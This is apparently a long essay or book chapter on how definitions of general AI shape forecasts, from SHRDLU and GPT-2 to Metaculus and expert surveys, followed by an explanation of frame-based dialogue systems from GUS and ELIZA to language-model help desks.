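Suppose a model writes what it learns in a notebook file and rereads the file the next morning. Without the notebook, it would score zero on long-term memory. With it, the model could probably tell the user how a draft novel from the day before ended. Burnell and colleagues would credit the system with long-term memory if the notebook were built in, while Hendrycks and colleagues would say that the notebook covers up a missing ability. Both descriptions are accurate, and people also use notebooks to remember things.

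It seems more useful to ask who put the knowledge into the harness. A notebook that the model fills itself and can use for any task makes the system broader. If engineers write a harness for one set of puzzles and build the winning strategies into it, a high score mainly reflects what the engineers knew. Under Chollet's definition, those strategies would count as prior knowledge, and the score would be discounted accordingly. Many real harnesses fall in between, with general tools plus a few pages of advice that somebody wrote after watching the model fail. Two scores are comparable only if their harnesses are, and a score without a description of the harness is very weak evidence that a model is general.

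## What the distinction does to forecasts

People who forecast general AI have to decide how much they can infer from success at one narrow task about ability at all the others. Some early researchers inferred far too much from a single success. Forecasters also have to define general AI before they can predict when it will arrive, and small choices of wording can move a forecast by decades.

### From one success to general progress

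In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, concluded that computers would not produce high-quality translations without human help. One of his examples was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a boy who has found his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but dictionaries and grammars don't contain that fact. A program would have needed a universal encyclopedia, an idea Bar-Hillel thought too fanciful to discuss.

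Translation programs could already produce rough drafts, and many of his colleagues expected good ones to follow with more work. Bar-Hillel considered this a common mistake in AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took it up as the "first-step fallacy" and was still developing it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The faulty reasoning goes like this:

1. A program can now do a small or simplified part of what intelligent people do.
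2. The rest differs from that part only in amount: more words, more objects, more rules.
3. The method that produced the first part will therefore produce the rest, given enough time, money and computing power.
4. So the program is a first step towards general intelligence, and the pace so far shows roughly when the last step will come.

Only the statement about what the program can do is an observation. The argument also depends on the claim that the rest of the problem is of the same kind. The program's success gives little support to that claim, because its designers picked a part they thought they could manage. Dreyfus compared such optimism to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. His brother Stuart, an engineer, preferred the example of a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards landing on the moon. This kind of progress can look convincing because the monkey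 is a few metres closer to the moon.

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT and finished around 1970, looked like a very large first step. It simulated a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and an arm to move them. The user typed ordinary English. If the user asked for a block with something on top of it, the program cleared the top first. If the user mentioned "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it couldn't identify which one the user meant. It could work out what "it" referred to, count the objects that fitted a description, and answer correctly that a block could support a pyramid. It could explain why it had moved a block by tracing the move back through its plan to the user's request. A user could define a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and then ask for one.

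In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but the forecast fits the mood of the time.

SHRDLU worked because Winograd had given it a complete description of its world, including every object's shape, size, colour and position. It could therefore settle an ambiguous phrase by checking which objects fitted. No such description exists for ordinary life, and even SHRDLU ran into this problem with ownership. Users could tell it which blocks they owned, and it answered questions about this correctly, but it recorded ownership only as a label on the block. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that the program had no grasp of what it is to own something.

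To supply that, Winograd would have had to add buying, lending and theft, which depend on money, promises and law, which in turn depend on other concepts. Adding an everyday concept meant adding dozens of others, whereas a new block needed only one more entry in the record. Dreyfus concluded that the blocks world was not a small piece of the everyday world, so nobody could reach the everyday world by enlarging it. Winograd came to similar doubts and published them with Fernando Flores in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986).

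Text prediction turned out very differently. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-2, a model they had trained only to predict the next piece of text on web pages. It produced rough summaries when the researchers typed "TL;DR:" after an article, though by the usual measure these were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It also translated a little French, although the researchers had tried to remove non-English pages from its training text.

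A year after GPT-2, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had much the same design but was more than a hundred times as large, did many of the same tasks far better and could often pick up a new one from a few examples in its prompt. Before GPT-3, a follower of Dreyfus could easily have dismissed such results as no real progress toward general intelligence. Developers of later assistants also trained them on instructions and people's ratings, so text prediction doesn't account for all of their ability, though it probably supplied most of the breadth.

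Predicting text is a single task, but a model will better predict how the toy-box story continues if it has learned that boxes don't fit into writing pens. The training had a narrow goal but used very broad material, and in a sense it gave the machine the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed.

A forecaster in 1970 could reasonably infer from SHRDLU that a program can converse well about a small, closed subject if somebody describes the subject to it completely. SHRDLU gave no grounds for predicting when general AI would arrive, because people would have had to repeat that work by hand for every new subject. GPT-2 supported a stronger inference, even though its summaries were much less impressive than SHRDLU's conversations. It had some ability at many tasks that nobody had prepared it for, and larger versions generally did better than smaller ones. This was a fair reason to expect a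 still larger model to improve across a wide range of tasks, but not to expect every ability to arrive this way. Six years after GPT-2, GPT-5 still scored zero for long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Dreyfus's argument shows that an early success is weak evidence for the last step, but people who use it sometimes forget that the last step may still come. Researchers still disagree about whether current methods can lead to AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 52.4 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be.

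### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. It combines them into a community median, the date by which an event seems as likely as not to have happened. Two of its questions are about general AI, and each sets four tests. The easier one is now about the first "weakly general" system, but it was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so the same kind of system counted as AGI without the qualifier "weakly".

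| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% on average on an exam-style question set by Hendrycks and colleagues |
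| Problem-solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS collection at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |
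| Who could do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

In a Turing test, such as the Loebner Prize contest, judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence in which readers need everyday knowledge to tell what a pronoun refers to, just as they needed it to interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example. It is named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU and published an early example of such a sentence.

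Both questions require one unified system that can, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, which rules out a bundle of narrow programs with one for each test. For both questions, the developers can make a confident, credible statement instead of giving a demonstration, and the question's author and two AI experts settle disputes by vote.

The criteria for the harder question have changed. The older wording, copied in *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the prediction-market site Manifold, also required at least 75 per cent in every subject of the question set. By March 2026, the version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* no longer included that condition. A system that scored 60 per cent in one subject and 95 in the others would have failed under the old wording but would pass under the new one. Forecasts with the same title can therefore be about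 different events.

In the second half of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. The middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weakly general system and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one.

The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved a long way, though not always in the same direction. It was 2050 in early 2020 and later October 2042, then fell within about a year to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. January 2026 passed with the question still open. By August 2025 the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was already April 2027, and it has since slipped by about another five months. The date for the harder question was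 September 2032 in March 2026 and has since moved about two years earlier.

It seems odd that the forecast date for the easier target should get later while models improve and the date for the harder one gets closer. The detailed criteria probably explain part of this. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four weakly general criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. Developers also have little reason to build a product that passes for a human under questioning, and the Loebner contest is no longer held. A model trained on much of the web may well have read more than the ten SAT exams allowed, and outsiders usually can't check. A forecaster might therefore give a late date while believing that the ability arrived long ago.

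### Every office job, every task or every occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. For its survey of April and May 2026, it defined AGI much more strictly, as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute fixed the human standard at 2025 performance, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals improve with the help of AI.

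The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' forecasts of when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when AGI itself would exist. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would reach such agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median year of 2047.

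People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition, which is that agreement comes this century. With a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, an overall probability of 50 per cent requires a conditional probability of 62.5 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so a straight line between the two reaches 62.5 per cent in about 2057, roughly seven years later than the quoted figure. This is rough arithmetic on group medians. A footnote in the same post gives yet another description of AGI, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard of skill over a vaguer range of tasks.

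The panel also forecast something much narrower than AGI, the length of software task that AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by the time a human expert needs for the task. The median expert expected a system to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, two decades earlier than they expected AGI. These nearer forecasts may be too cautious. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May. This gives some reason to suspect that 2050 is too late as well, but only limited reason, because inferring performance in every office occupation from performance on software tasks is the kind of inference that Bar-Hillel warned about.

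The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016, and it asks about general AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave these median dates:

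| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

According to *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the 2016 forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061, and asking about occupations instead had already produced "strikingly later estimates".

Taken literally, the answers contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition requires only that people could build the machines, not that anyone uses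 them. Respondents may still have assumed adoption. They may also have pictured particular jobs, such as surgeon or nanny, which makes the hard parts more vivid than the phrase "every task" does.

The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The survey team is not sure why the gap is so wide, though differences in definitions and question format may contribute. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited replied, leaving 1,580 for the analysis. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

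### One system under five definitions

Suppose that next March a laboratory shows a system that passes seven of the eight Metaculus tests, including those for conversation, exams, programming and game-playing, but cannot assemble the model car.

| Definition | Has general AI arrived? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Yes, in March | None of its four tests involves a robot |
| Metaculus, first general system | No | The model car is one of its four tests |
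| Forecasting Research Institute | Not yet known | Physical work doesn't count, but the tests don't show that the system beats top professionals in every office job at an acceptable cost |
| AI Impacts, every task | No | Assembling things is a task |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | No | Some workers assemble things for a living |

A newspaper could use the same facts in April to report either that general AI had arrived or that it was years away, and cite a well-known forecasting question for either claim.

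If the missing ability is instead playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first general system would exist while the weakly general question stayed open, because only that question includes the game. The weakly general criteria are easier overall, but they are not a subset of the general criteria.

### Definitions or disagreement about progress

These sources give some idea of how much of the spread between forecasts comes from definitions and how much from disagreement about progress, but none of them calculates the two shares.

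Wording has its largest measured effect in the AI Impacts surveys. Different respondents from the same pool answered the two questions, so the 56-year gap comes mainly from how AI Impacts described the target. The form of the question matters even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which the chance reaches 50 per cent, and others for the chance by a given year. Such differences can move estimates by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues. The two definitions should produce similar dates, so the gap also suggests that many respondents have no firm view of the date and base their answer on whatever the question brings to mind.

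The definitions matter less on Metaculus, where the two medians are a little over three years apart and the middle half of the forecast for the first general system covers more than eight years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the middle half of the experts' forecasts under one definition covers 26 years, from 2039 to 2065.

Some of that width is each person's own uncertainty, and some is disagreement between people. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts. Their figure covers all the panel's questions up to then, so the split for AGI alone may differ. But everyone on the panel reads the same wording, so a large disagreement remains after the definition is fixed. Sarma and colleagues likewise observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations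 and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of their review of the field, and researchers checked it.

People given the same definition of AGI can still interpret it differently. The Cybernews poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its original training. Of the 103 researchers, 22.3 per cent said it already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 per cent said it would never exist. Those who say it exists have access to the same models as those who disagree, so part of their disagreement must be about what counts as a "wide range" or "well-trained". The sample is small, but a larger one would have the same problem.

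Changes over time in a repeated survey are easier to interpret than differences between separate forecasts. AI Impacts kept its definitions largely the same, and both of its dates moved earlier in each survey after 2022, so researchers have come to expect faster progress. The twenty-year gap between the Metaculus date of 2030 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 doesn't show that one group expects faster progress than the other, because the definitions differ and different people answered. Metaculus requires a robot and only a handful of tests, while the institute requires mastery of every office job but no robot. Asking the same forecasters both questions would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

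## How a task-restricted dialogue system works

SHRDLU could hold a conversation about blocks because Terry Winograd had described every block to it. A few years later, Winograd joined Daniel Bobrow and four others at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to work on a more practical subject, air travel. In 1977 they published GUS, the Genial Understander System, a program that acted as a travel agent for clients who wanted a simple return trip to one city in California. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), traces the design from GUS to later phone assistants such as Apple's Siri, which brought it into wide commercial use around 2010.

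### Why GUS kept to one subject

Bobrow and colleagues explained the restriction on the first page of their paper, which Maas (2022) reproduces in the lecture slides *Dialog system design. GUS and frame-based dialog systems. Alexa Skills Kit*. A program that keeps to one subject can converse fairly realistically without covering all of human knowledge or all of English. Its users also have a definite purpose, which leaves fewer possible meanings for each sentence. And the program can steer the conversation towards what it can do.

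*Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) reprints a conversation with GUS. The client asked to go to San Diego on May 28. GUS asked what time he wanted to leave, and he replied that he had to be there before 10 am. This gave GUS an arrival time instead of a departure time, and it offered a flight landing at 9.15. The client asked about the next flight, which landed at 10.00, and then chose "the first one". GUS correctly confirmed the 9.15 arrival and went on to arrange the return.

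The client gave his name as Dan Bobrow, one of the program's designers, so he was not an ordinary customer. Bobrow and colleagues acknowledged that GUS was meant for a sympathetic and highly cooperative person. They had built it to study conversation, and they admitted that there were much more convenient ways to plan a trip. GUS therefore shows that the design can work but provides little evidence about whether anyone would want it.

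### One flight request, stage by stage

The design depends on a frame, which is like a blank form listing what the system must find out before it can act. Each blank is a slot. Jurafsky and Martin's example for flights has slots for origin city, destination city, departure date, departure time, arrival date and arrival time. Each slot accepts only one type of value, such as a city or a date, and comes with a question for the user, such as "Where are you going?"

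Suppose a customer types, "I need a flight from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday."

**Domain and intent.** The system first classifies the domain, or general subject, such as air travel, alarm clocks or calendars. A system with only one domain skips this step. The system then classifies the intent, or what the user wants done. For example, asking which airlines fly from Boston to San Francisco and asking to book a flight both fall under air travel, but the first is a request for information and the second is a request for a booking. The domain and intent together determine which frame to fill.

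Next the system picks out the values, a step called **slot filling**. GUS used handwritten rules for this, and many commercial systems still did in 2021. One simple rule recognises a request for an alarm if the sentence contains "wake me", "get me up", "set the alarm" or "set an alarm". Its matches will rarely be wrong, but it misses "make sure I'm awake at six". Covering more phrasings takes more rules, and some research systems had thousands.

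Most later systems learn from sentences that people have labelled. The model gives every word a tag that marks it as the beginning of a slot's value, a continuation of that value, or outside any slot. In the customer's sentence, "San" begins the destination, "Francisco" continues it, "Tuesday" begins the departure date, and "need" is outside any slot. With n slots there are 2n + 1 possible tags, so the flight frame has 13. A further step converts the words to a standard form. For example, "San Francisco" and "SF" both become the airport code SFO.

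Developers often combine the two methods. They write rules first, use them to label incoming messages, and train a model on those labels. The model often outperforms the rules, although Jurafsky and Martin note that rules may remain more reliable for complicated cases such as negation ("not on Tuesday").

**State tracking.** The state tracker keeps the whole frame up to date as the conversation continues. Suppose the customer's second message is "I have to be there by noon" and the third is "Actually, make it Wednesday." The frame changes like this:

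| Slot | After the first message | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin city | Boston | Boston | Boston |
| Destination city | San Francisco | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| Departure date | Tuesday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Departure time | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Arrival date | Tuesday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Arrival time | Empty | Before noon | Before noon |

The customer never mentioned an arrival date, so a rule attached to the departure date filled it in, on the assumption that a short flight lands the day it leaves. The rule has to run again when the customer changes the departure to Wednesday. Otherwise, the arrival date in the frame will be a day before the departure date.

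**Choosing the next act.** The dialogue policy decides what the system does next. It chooses a dialogue act, which is a label for what a turn does in the conversation, such as requesting a value, giving information or confirming something. The simplest policy asks questions until every slot is full, then searches a database and reports the result. After the first message, it would request the departure time.

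After the second message, the same policy would ask for the departure time again, which would annoy a customer who has just said that only the arrival time matters. The designer therefore has to specify that either time is enough. With that exception, the system searches the timetable and might find a flight that leaves at 8.00 and lands at 11.40. When the customer changes the day, it searches again.

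Finally, the system turns the chosen act into words. The usual method is a template with gaps, such as "There is a flight from [origin] to [destination] at [time]." More advanced systems learn to write such sentences from examples, still leaving gaps for the names and times. The reply should also acknowledge what the caller said. If a caller answers "No" and the system replies "What's next?", the caller can't tell whether the answer registered. Starting the reply with "Okay" solves this.

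### Slot errors and confirmation

A system can fill most of a frame correctly and still fail the user. Jurafsky and Martin give the request "Make an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104," from which a system extracts the right person, the right room and the time 11:30. The slot error rate is the number of slots that the system inserted, left out or got wrong, divided by the number it should have filled:

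slot error rate = (0 inserted + 0 left out + 1 wrong) / 3 = 1/3

(Their text introduces the measure as the share of slots with correct values, but the formula counts the errors, as the name implies.)

Two thirds of the form is correct, but the user will arrive an hour late. This conversation is a failure under the task success rate, which is the share of conversations in which the system completes the user's task correctly. The chance of at least one error also rises with the number of slots. If a system fills each slot correctly 95 per cent of the time, and mistakes in different slots are independent, it fills all six slots of the flight frame correctly about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). Roughly one customer in four would get a wrong booking unless someone caught the mistake.

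Confirmation is meant to catch it. Speech recognisers usually produce a confidence score with each transcription, based on how probable the recogniser's model makes the words. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds on that score, α, β and γ. If a designer sets them at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, a caller who seems to have asked for Shanghai gets one of these responses:

| Confidence | Response | Example |
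|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Reject what the caller said | "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that." |
| 0.4 to just under 0.7 | Confirm explicitly | "You want to go to Shanghai. Is that correct?" |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | Confirm implicitly | "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" |
| 0.9 and above | Accept without confirming | "What day would you like to leave?" |

Explicit confirmation makes mistakes easy to fix, since the caller only has to say no, but it is slow and tedious if it follows every answer. Implicit confirmation saves a turn, but a caller who hears the wrong city has to interrupt and explain. The right thresholds depend on how serious a mistake would be. A designer might let the system accept a doubtful song title without asking, but have it confirm every detail of a nonrefundable ticket.

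Late corrections are especially hard for speech systems to handle. In an early system called TOOT, the recogniser got words wrong twice as often when callers were correcting it as at other times. People tend to exaggerate when they repeat themselves ("I said BAL-TI-MORE"), which makes them sound different from ordinary speech. A system that skips a confirmation may therefore have to correct a mistake using speech it recognises less accurately.

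The speech recogniser's confidence score covers only the transcription. The score can be very high for the words "the first one" even when a later stage picks the wrong flight, and no threshold on the score will prevent that error.

### ELIZA, which could talk about anything

Eleven years before GUS, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966), a program with almost the opposite strengths. Keywords trigger its rules. One rule matches "you", then some words, then "me", and builds a question from the words in between, so "You hate me" becomes "What makes you think I hate you". Some keywords outrank others, so ELIZA responds to "everybody" rather than "I" in "I know everybody laughed at me" and replies, "Who in particular are you thinking of?" If it finds no keyword, it produces something like "Please go on", or returns to an earlier remark it stored when the user mentioned "my"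 father or "my" boyfriend.

Weizenbaum's program ELIZA could reply without knowing anything about the subject of the conversation. He gave it the role of a psychotherapist from a school that reflects patients' statements back to them. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, rather than that she knows nothing about boats. The role made the program's ignorance so easy to overlook that one member of Weizenbaum's staff asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

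If a customer told ELIZA "I need a flight to Boston", its general rule for "I" would produce "You say you need a flight to Boston". The conversation could continue for an hour without getting closer to a ticket, because ELIZA has no frame to fill, no timetable to search and no point at which a task is finished. Some users evidently valued talking to it, so it had some use. But although it accepted a far wider range of subjects than GUS, it could not have arranged even the simple trip that GUS did.

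A booking system most needs a working connection between the conversation and something outside it, such as a timetable or a reservation. The number of subjects a program covers is a poor guide to what it can get done, and restricting it to one subject doesn't make it useful on its own.

### A general model with a job

Modern assistants usually start with a large language model that can already discuss almost anything. An airline that wants a help desk then adds four things:

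- **Instructions** in the prompt, which describe the job, the tone and the subjects to avoid.
- **A store of documents**, such as baggage rules and refund policies. When a customer writes, a search program finds the passages closest in meaning to the message and adds them to the text the model receives.
- **A few permitted actions**, such as searching for flights or changing a seat. The model cannot carry them out itself. It produces a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software checks the request, runs it and returns the result as text.
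- **A rule for handover**, which says when to pass the conversation to a person. The airline might require it when a customer asks for a human, when two attempts have failed, or when a refund exceeds a certain sum.

The customer travelling from Boston would get much the same service from this system. The model may respond to the first message with a question about the time. Once the customer mentions noon, it produces a flight search request with Boston, San Francisco, Tuesday and the deadline filled in. After "Actually, make it Wednesday", it produces the same request with the new date. Nobody had to write a rule for the arrival date or an exception for the empty departure time.

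Newer systems still use a frame, however. A flight search has named blanks, or parameters, and it won't run without the necessary ones. *Can Current Task-oriented Dialogue Models Automate Real-world Scenarios in the Wild?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the slots of older systems as corresponding to such parameters. In both designs, somebody has to define the action and decide what information it requires. The main change is that the model now handles most of the conversation before the action.

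The state of the conversation has become harder to inspect. In the older design, an engineer could open the frame after any turn and see that the system had recorded the date as Wednesday. A basic language-model assistant has no frame, so the software sends the model the transcript again at every turn. If the assistant books the wrong day, the engineer can read the whole conversation and still not know where the error occurred. Some developers therefore keep an explicit frame alongside the model.

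### What each design restricts

| | Slot-filling system | Assistant on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Those that have a frame | Those that the instructions allow, though the model can discuss others |
| The user's wording | Phrasings that the rules or training sentences cover | Almost any |
| The system's wording | Usually templates written in advance | Composed afresh each time |
| Actions | Those that programmers have built | Those that programmers have built and the owner has allowed |
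| Who leads | Mostly the system, by asking about empty slots | Either side |
| Work by hand | Frames, questions, rules or labelled sentences, policy, templates, actions | Instructions, documents, actions, handover rule, tests |
| An unforeseen request | Rejection, a repeated question or the wrong frame | An attempt at an answer, which may be right, wrong or against the owner's policy |

The older systems varied in how firmly they led the conversation. Maas describes the simplest kind as working through a fixed list of questions and ignoring or misinterpreting anything that isn't a direct answer. A frame allows more freedom, because a customer can give the cities, the day and the time in one sentence, and the system can fill all those slots and skip the questions. GUS also let its client interrupt to ask about another flight, but it could respond only to the interruptions its designers had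 provided for. A language model can usually follow a customer who asks about luggage halfway through a booking and then goes back to the booking.

Some of the assistant's restrictions are firmer than others. Ordinary software enforces the list of actions, so if the airline hasn't connected the model to the refund system, no conversation can make it pay a refund. The limits on subjects usually depend on instructions, which the model may fail to follow, and testing can show how well they hold. Even a model that cannot pay a refund can tell a customer that the money is on its way. A slot-filling system will make that mistake only if someone has written the sentence and attached it to the wrong outcome.

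The difference is clearest when a customer asks a system something its designers didn't plan for, such as whether she can carry her late father's ashes in the cabin. A slot-filling system without a frame for this might classify it as a question about hand luggage and ask for the dimensions of the bag. The reply would be painful, but she would see at once that the system had failed.

A language model would almost certainly understand her question. If the airline's documents cover human remains, it could explain the rule kindly and clearly. If they don't, it should transfer her to a person, but it may instead make up a plausible rule based on other airlines' websites in its training text. She would have little reason to doubt it until she reached the airport. The broad training that helps the model understand the question can also lead it to a wrong answer, so the owner has to check for errors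 that customers won't notice.

### The limit of slot-filling

Lee and colleagues, most of whom worked at the South Korean company NAVER, argue that slot-filling systems suit only simple cases because developers must specify the slots, actions and policy for each task in advance. They support this with ordinary examples rather than an experiment.

A customer orders two pizzas, a pepperoni and a shrimp. If the slot for the pizza's name takes only one value, the order doesn't fit. The designer can let the slot hold a list, but then the customer asks for both in regular size and later changes the pepperoni to a large. The system has to record which size belongs to which pizza, so it needs a separate set of slots for each. In another example, a customer with a 16:30 reservation asks to move it two hours later. The new time, 18:30, appears nowhere in the conversation, so the system needs an extra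 component to calculate it.

A programmer could fix any of these problems in about an afternoon, but each fix covers only the case somebody thought of, and the cases multiply quickly. In a refund system, for example, a customer who asks whether a purchase made with a certain coupon qualifies for a full refund can be told that the policy is to return 80 per cent. Another customer says only that her refund is two dollars short. She doesn't know whether she used a coupon, so she can't fill the slot that would explain the missing money. A person at the help desk would look up her purchase and work backwards. Lee and colleagues consider it unmanageable to write every such exception into a policy.

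Some tasks also require a decision halfway through. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an email customer's account has been blocked. A human agent finds the account, checks that this is its first block, removes the block and records a reason, all by clicking through pages designed for people. A conventional dialogue system would need programmers to build dedicated actions for each step, and a large help desk has hundreds of such procedures. Lee and colleagues suggested having a language model operate the ordinary pages instead. They presented this as a concept for others to develop.

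Some companies had already tried to avoid specifying tasks. GoButler, one of a wave of start-ups between 2013 and 2017, let customers send any request by text message and employed people to carry it out. It planned to collect enough conversations to automate most of the work. According to Maas, the data could not cover every possible task, and many tasks were too complicated for software to carry out even when it could interpret the request. The results of these experiments included assistants for single, valuable services and better tools for building them.

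Slot-filling therefore worked best for tasks with a few independent blanks and one obvious action at the end, such as setting an alarm or booking a table. Lee and colleagues add that in these simple cases a website or an app often works better than a conversation, since it can show all the blanks at once. That criticism is fair for a chat window on a booking page, but much less so for someone who is driving or has only a telephone.

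## The argument that a restricted dialogue system can be useful without general intelligence

Slot-filling systems set alarms and booked tables without general intelligence, and during the chatbot boom of the mid-2010s some people in the business argued that such systems had never needed it. *Why real A.I. isn't needed for chatbots*, an essay on the technology news site VentureBeat, gives the popular form of the argument. It probably dates from 2016 or soon after, since it cites Brexit as a topical example. The essay uses "A.I." to mean a machine that nobody could tell from a person in conversation, which is much closer to general AI than to what most researchers mean by the term.

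The essay's main example is a salesperson in a large clothes shop. She can help a customer who wants a shirt, but she has to pass him to a colleague if he asks about shoes, and she probably can't help if he asks how Brexit will affect the British economy. Nobody thinks this makes her bad at her job. Likewise, a bot on a shoe site needs to know only about shoes, and if the subject is small enough, its designers can supply the knowledge by brute force. Another example is the first autopilots, built in 1912 from little more than gyroscopes and an altimeter, which could fly a plane in good conditions with no intelligence at all.

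The essay also says that human-like AI "isn't close" and may never exist. That forecast is now outdated. A language model can discuss shirts, shoes and Brexit in one conversation, and some researchers think general AI has already arrived. But the argument never depended on the forecast, because a job that doesn't require a certain ability still doesn't require it after somebody builds a machine that has it.

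### The case for specialists

In 2026, when the machines were very different, Goldfeder and colleagues similarly claimed that an intelligence does not have to be general to be extremely useful. Their shortest argument is that people are useful even though they are, in the paper's view, specialists. Readers who think people are general will reject that premise, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. A chess engine is clearly narrow and clearly useful to someone who wants good chess moves.

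They also make a stronger claim, that specialists tend to outperform generalists at the specialists' own tasks. In ecology, an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. In machine learning, training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them if the tasks compete for the model's capacity, which is called negative transfer. Planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, but a program that handles only certain kinds of environment can avoid this by exploiting their structure. Their best example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction because its developers designed and trained it for that task. They conclude that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be given to separate AI systems.

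This argument is convincing for proteins and laundry, which have almost nothing in common, but less convincing for conversation. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, and a complaint about a refund shares most of its structure with the rest of English. They also point out that some large models send each request to specialised parts of the network, and they count this as specialisation. But an airline that buys such a model gets all the parts, so it still has to control a general model.

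The popular argument needs only the weaker claim. A restricted system has to be worth having, even if some other system would be better.

### The premises

The argument is easier to assess with its assumptions written out:

1. A dialogue system is useful if it finishes a task that somebody wants done, whether or not it resembles a person.
2. In a small enough domain, people can list everything the system needs to know.
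3. Users keep to that domain, or reach a person when they leave it.
4. The system's mistakes inside the domain are rare, cheap or easy to notice.

A system that meets all four conditions is useful, and none of them requires general intelligence. The VentureBeat essay explicitly defends only the first two. Its example of a salesperson who hands a customer to a colleague implies the third. It says almost nothing about mistakes, except that autopilots can manage benign conditions.

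### Finishing a task and resembling a person

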